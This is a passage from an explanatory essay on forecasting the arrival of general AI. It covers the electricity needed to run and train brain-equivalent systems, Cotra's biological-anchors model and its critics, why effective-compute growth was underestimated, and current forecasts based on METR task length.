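Existing sites have enough power to run one system even if the brain's computation is near the top of the plausible range. A site full of Rubin GPUs running at peak speed would need about 630 megawatts to reach 10²¹ FLOP/s, or about 60% of New Carlisle's capacity. Chips run much slower in practice, so the system might need several sites.

On the same assumptions, even a simulation as detailed as Blue Brain's, at 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s, would need roughly 280 gigawatts, about a quarter of US generating capacity. Nobody is likely to build such a machine, and real simulations would run less efficiently, but 280 gigawatts is far below the hundreds of terawatts that the Erasi equation gives.

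Electricity is a much bigger obstacle to running many brain-equivalent systems than to running the first one. An H100 that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s needs about 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the data centre's other equipment. The 30 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2025 could therefore run about 17 million brain-equivalents, if the chips ran at peak speed and did nothing else. A billion would need 1.8 terawatts, half of the world's average electricity generation. If the energy efficiency of chips continued to improve by 40% a year for a decade, they would need about 60 gigawatts, which is close to what the IEA expects AI to use in 2030.

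But if the brain performs 10²¹ FLOP/s, all 30 gigawatts could run only about 17 systems. General AI would be possible but extremely scarce, and it couldn't do a large share of the world's work without decades of chip improvements or much more efficient software.

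## What the gap has implied for forecast dates, and how those forecasts fared

How far away general AI looks depends on how fast computing improves, as well as on how much more of it machines need. To turn a gap into a date, forecasters count the factors of ten in it and divide by the number of factors of ten gained each year:

years = log₁₀(gap) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

If training runs must grow 1,000-fold, and developers can afford to make them ten times larger each year, the wait is three years.

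Which growth rate to use depends on the question. If a machine has to run on a fixed amount of power, more efficient chips help, but cheaper chips and bigger budgets don't. A developer paying for one very large training run benefits from lower prices, more spending and better software. Forecasters multiply these three gains together and call the result effective compute.

| What closes the gap | Growth per year | Years per factor of 10 | Years per factor of 1,000 |
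|---|---|---|---|
| Chip efficiency alone | 1.4-fold | 6.8 | 21 |
| Effective compute, as forecasters expected in the early 2020s | 3.6-fold | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Effective compute, as later measured | 10.7-fold | 1.0 | 2.9 |

An uncertainty of a factor of 1,000 therefore moves the date by two decades in the first row and by three years in the last. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by more than a factor of 1,000. Using 10²¹ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵ adds 41 years to the forecast if only chips improve, but less than six at the measured growth in effective compute.

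Forecasting a date by dividing the gap by the growth rate means assuming that growth will stay steady and that a machine with enough computation will be generally intelligent. The earliest forecasts were wrong because the second assumption was false.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec, inventor Ray Kurzweil and future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg pioneered this kind of forecast, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). They estimated how many operations the brain performs each second and predicted that AGI would arrive when computers could match that number. In 1988 Moravec predicted 2010, and in 1999 he revised this to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

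Moravec did better at predicting hardware. In 1998 he expected that at some point in the 2020s, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a brain has. By 2020 a V100 GPU costing about $10,000 could perform 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is within the range of 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that his comparison with the retina implies for the brain.

General AI didn't arrive with the hardware, because a computer that can run a system may be far too slow to train it. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that training GPT-3 on the kind of computer that runs it would take tens to hundreds of years.

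### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) instead estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith wrote his report on the brain, and she used his analysis.

Her main estimates multiply three quantities:

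training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

For the first, she took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied it by ten, because she assumed AI would be somewhat less efficient. The number of examples depends on the number of parameters, which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses.

Cotra calls the length of an example the horizon, which is roughly how long it takes to find out whether a change to the model made it better or worse. In Alexander's illustration, someone playing a slot machine learns the result in a second, while someone starting a company might wait ten years. Cotra didn't know which kind of task an AI would have to learn from, so she made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons.

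Of her three other estimates, one starts from the computation a brain performs while growing up, one from all the computation in the history of animal evolution, and one assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The table gives Epoch AI's medians for these estimates and Cotra's weights, which are her probabilities that each is roughly right.

| Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
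|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-like network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Size of the genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-like network, horizon up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-like network, horizon up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Animal evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

Cotra's lifetime estimate started from the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs while growing up. She multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because AI models need far more data than people do and lack the knowledge that babies may be born with. She then gave less probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, because if those amounts were enough, someone would probably have built general AI by then.

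To estimate the computation performed over evolution, she assumed that our typical ancestor was about as clever as a nematode, a tiny worm. With 10²¹ of them alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ FLOP/s, the total over 10¹⁶ seconds is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Energy gives a rough check on Cotra's figure. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt started from the sunlight that reached Earth and converted it into FLOP. They got an upper bound of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ at the efficiency of the whole body. The lower of these two bounds is a fifth of Cotra's figure, a difference that the growth in compute she expected would cover in little more than a year.

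Finally, Cotra estimated when a developer could afford each amount of computation. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better software would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Together, these assumptions gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

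In 2022, Alexander changed several of these assumptions. He gave the lifetime estimate more weight, cut the maximum spending to a tenth, and assumed that software would improve faster and hardware prices would fall more slowly. The median only moved from 2052 to about 2065 because the changes partly cancelled out, which made the model look more robust than it was.

### The handicap for being less efficient than a brain

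Some people treat the brain's efficiency as a reason to expect AGI later. One commenter on *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* wrote that a large efficiency advantage would suggest AGI was further away or needed more theoretical breakthroughs. Cotra's model shows how much this could matter, because she based its tenfold handicap for AI partly on energy.

Christiano compared machines with their counterparts in nature. A dialysis machine uses about 170 watts, averaged over the week, to do what kidneys do on perhaps half a watt, but solar panels convert sunlight slightly more efficiently than leaves. According to Cotra's summary, machines typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make.

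In Cotra's main estimates, the handicap increases the computation needed for training in two ways. A model that needs ten times as many FLOP/s uses more computation on each example, and because it also has about ten times as many parameters, it needs more examples to learn from. Its training therefore takes about 100 times as much computation, which delays the date by 3.6 years at the growth rate Cotra expected and by two years at the rate measured later.

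David Schneider-Joseph thinks the handicap had little to do with AI. In a comment that Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422* (2026), Schneider-Joseph quotes a starting figure from Cotra of about 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one. He says the comparisons with kidneys and leaves would have given nearly the same figure 20 years earlier or later, even though learning algorithms changed enormously over that time. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this.

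The 2.5 orders of magnitude are more than the one in Cotra's main calculation and slightly less than the three in her lifetime estimate. Using 2.5 throughout would have raised her main estimates by about another factor of 1,000, adding 5.4 years at the growth she expected.

Schneider-Joseph is right that dialysis machines are not evidence about the state of machine learning in 2020. But Cotra also compared AI systems with animals, and that comparison does depend on the algorithms of the time. For example, DeepMind's program for the computer game StarCraft performed about as much computation as a honeybee's brain and seemed about as impressive, though it is hard to say what makes a bee as impressive as a StarCraft player.

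### Do brain comparisons tell us anything about dates?

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. In his view, brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He made the same point about electricity, arguing that nobody should have expected AGI as soon as engineers could supply a computer with the 20 watts a brain uses.

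Alexander illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will travel through space. The moon travels through space, so the scientist measures it, plots the growing size of ships and predicts that space travel will begin when a ship is as big as the moon. The trend in ship sizes is real, but the predicted date is worthless because a ship doesn't need to be as big as the moon to travel through space.

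One answer is that a large enough computer could find a solution by brute force, just as a program could in principle play perfect Go by searching every possible game. On this view, better ideas only reduce the computation needed, which Cotra's model already allows for by including software progress. Alexander has the Victorian scientist reply similarly that a long enough ship could be stood on its end and climbed into space.

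Yudkowsky also suspected that the 2050 date came from habit. He cited a rule, attributed to the writer Charles Platt, that people always predict strong AI is about 30 years away. Alexander added that Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who predicted 2023 in a 1993 speech, knew the rule and may have been joking.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Predicted date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
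| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 | 22 |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2023 | 30 |
| Moravec | 1999 | 2040 | 41 |
| Kurzweil, Legg | about 2000 | late 2020s | nearly 30 |
| Cotra | 2020 | 2050 | 30 |

The pattern is suggestive, but Moravec's two forecasts don't fit it, and a few famous predictions can't show why people chose their dates.

Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms but defended Cotra's method in his essay *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Cotra thought there was about an 80% chance that the computing in her long-horizon estimate, or less, would be enough, and a 90% chance for her evolution estimate. If someone discovers a better method first, AI comes sooner, and the estimate still works as an upper limit.

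That limit also has a weakness, because evolution's computation is enough only if developers can search at least as well as evolution did. Lin's *Biological anchors external review* argues that nobody knows how to specify a set of possible AI designs that both contains general intelligence and can be searched efficiently.

As Karnofsky defends them, these estimates are useful mainly as evidence against very late dates. Like Carlsmith's figures, they suggest how much computation would be enough, but an argument that energy demands will delay AGI has to show how much is necessary.

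### Why the forecast was probably too late

Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022, according to the links below her *Draft report on AI timelines*. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended her model to include AI systems that speed up AI research, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043.

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* used a high median requirement for AGI, 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods. The requirement affects both when AI arrives and how fast it spreads through the economy. At 10³⁶, he gave a 30% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work to all of it within three years. At 10³¹, the chance rose to 70%, because growing budgets and better software would make up the smaller remaining shortfall in compute sooner.

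In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in these models with Epoch AI's data and its projections of companies' plans. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Crox's figure was 10.7-fold, according to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

They had predicted the boom in data centres fairly well. Computation grew 3.6-fold a year, compared with the roughly 2.8-fold that their figures imply. They underestimated software progress by more, expecting a 1.3-fold improvement a year when it was threefold. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for about three-quarters of the total underestimate.

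Cotra had relied mainly on one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. That is a halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress on transformative AI because researchers can't practise directly on a system that doesn't exist yet. But even halving every 16 months is only a 1.7-fold gain each year. Alexander attributes the difference to AlexNet being an easy target, on which researchers had already made the easiest improvements.

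Cotra had warned readers that she knew little about the growth rates. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that she spent most of her time on the computation needed for training and relatively little on these rates. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had also complained that the software forecast was based on one paper about image classifiers.

When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the median moved to 2030. The change shows that the assumed growth rate can matter more to a forecast than decades of argument about the brain. Twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the gap in Cotra's model as of 2020, take 22 years to close at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. The corrected model is still unproven, since AGI hasn't arrived and the computing requirement remains a guess.

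Alexander concludes that one wrong number can ruin an otherwise good forecast. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as people now commonly expect. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised the model for treating growth rates as single values rather than ranges, which made it overconfident.

In reply to Alexander, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested less charitably that 2050 was simply a respectable answer, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if she had used a faster rate for software progress. Alexander answered that she had little choice, because almost no other studies of software progress existed. Ngo pointed out that her 2022 update changed about five other things to reach an earlier date, so the model left room for judgement. Neither explanation can be ruled out, but the median should have wide error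 bars either way, because a few judgement calls can move it.

Yudkowsky had expected earlier dates because he thought either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find better ones. Alexander thinks this reasoning held up, and that most of the progress came from existing methods. He sees the reasoning models of 2024 as a real change, but too small to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. Other critics disagree, because these models gain ability from computation used while answering, which Cotra's training estimates didn't cover.

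### What forecasters use now

Most prominent forecasts now start from what AI systems can do. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also considers forecasting from AI companies' revenue, but nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to AGI. Test scores have a similar problem, because models can get top scores on a test without being able to do a whole job.

The research organisation METR measures task length instead. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length at which an AI system succeeds about half the time. In February 2026, Alexander put this at about six hours, doubling roughly every five months. At that rate, AI would reach tasks that take a person a month of work, or about 167 hours, in early 2028:

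log₂(167 ÷ 6) × 5 months ≈ 24 months

The seven-month doubling time that METR found earlier would put the date in late 2028. The AI Futures forecasters guess that AI needs to handle tasks that take a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously speed up its own development.

*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* criticised people for inferring short timelines from straight lines on graphs. In 2026 its author added that this criticism seemed wrong. The trend has continued, but it still covers only well-defined tasks on a computer. A system that can program for a day may not be able to tie a shoelace, which takes a person a few seconds.

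Other forecasts focus on when AI will automate AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) says that if trends hold, agents may match people on months-long research projects in under a decade. Some economic models then predict many years of progress in a few months. Longterm Wiki summarises a simplified METR model in which AI does about 99% of AI research by around 2032.

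CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, describes a disagreement among experts over the early evidence. Some see AI's growing role in research as a step towards full automation, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Faster research may not bring proportionally faster progress if experiments still have to wait for computers.

Leaders of AI companies generally give early dates. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In November, Digg reported that Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%. This is close to the date he predicted around 2000, although by 2026 he had much more to base a forecast on than the brain's operations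 per second.

Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, but an analysis from Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, put the chance of that at about 6%.

Outside panels give later dates for a more demanding milestone. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent forecasting record, said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before many of the year's biggest results.

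The 2028 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently. An AI system could have a typical person's range of abilities long before it beats top lawyers, engineers and accountants at everything they do. Company leaders also benefit when investors expect AGI soon, though the leaders can see unreleased systems that outside forecasters can't.

### Where electricity enters the forecasts

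None of these milestones depends on how much power the system uses. Electricity matters to the forecasts mainly because it limits how fast developers can increase computation.

Grok 4's training used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. If software had improved threefold a year since 2020, training an equally capable model with 2020 methods would have taken 243 times as much, or 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is more than Cotra's median estimate based on a human lifetime. Since Grok 4 didn't transform the world, the median was probably too low.

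The next table starts from Grok 4 and assumes that effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, the computation in the largest run grows 3.6-fold a year, and energy per FLOP falls at the rate implied by the 40% trend in chip efficiency.

| Cotra's estimate | Year a run reaches it | Electricity for that run |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, 10³² FLOP | 2028 | 4.5 TWh |
| Medium horizon, 3 × 10³⁴ | 2030 | 44 TWh |
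| Long horizon, 10³⁷ | 2033 | 440 TWh |
| Evolution, 10⁴¹ | 2037 | 17,000 TWh |

The medium-horizon run would draw about 10 gigawatts for six months, which is roughly the power forecasters expect the largest AI systems to have by 2030. The long-horizon run would use almost three times as much electricity as all the world's AI-focused data centres used in 2025. The evolution run would need more than half of the world's electricity for a year, so the 2037 date isn't realistic.

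If the electricity used for the largest training run stopped growing after Grok 4, chips would still become 1.4 times as efficient each year and software three times as efficient, so effective compute would grow 4.2-fold a year. The medium-horizon estimate would then come within reach in early 2034 instead of 2030. But some software improvements help only in larger runs, so software progress might slow too. If it slowed to twofold a year, the date would be 2037.
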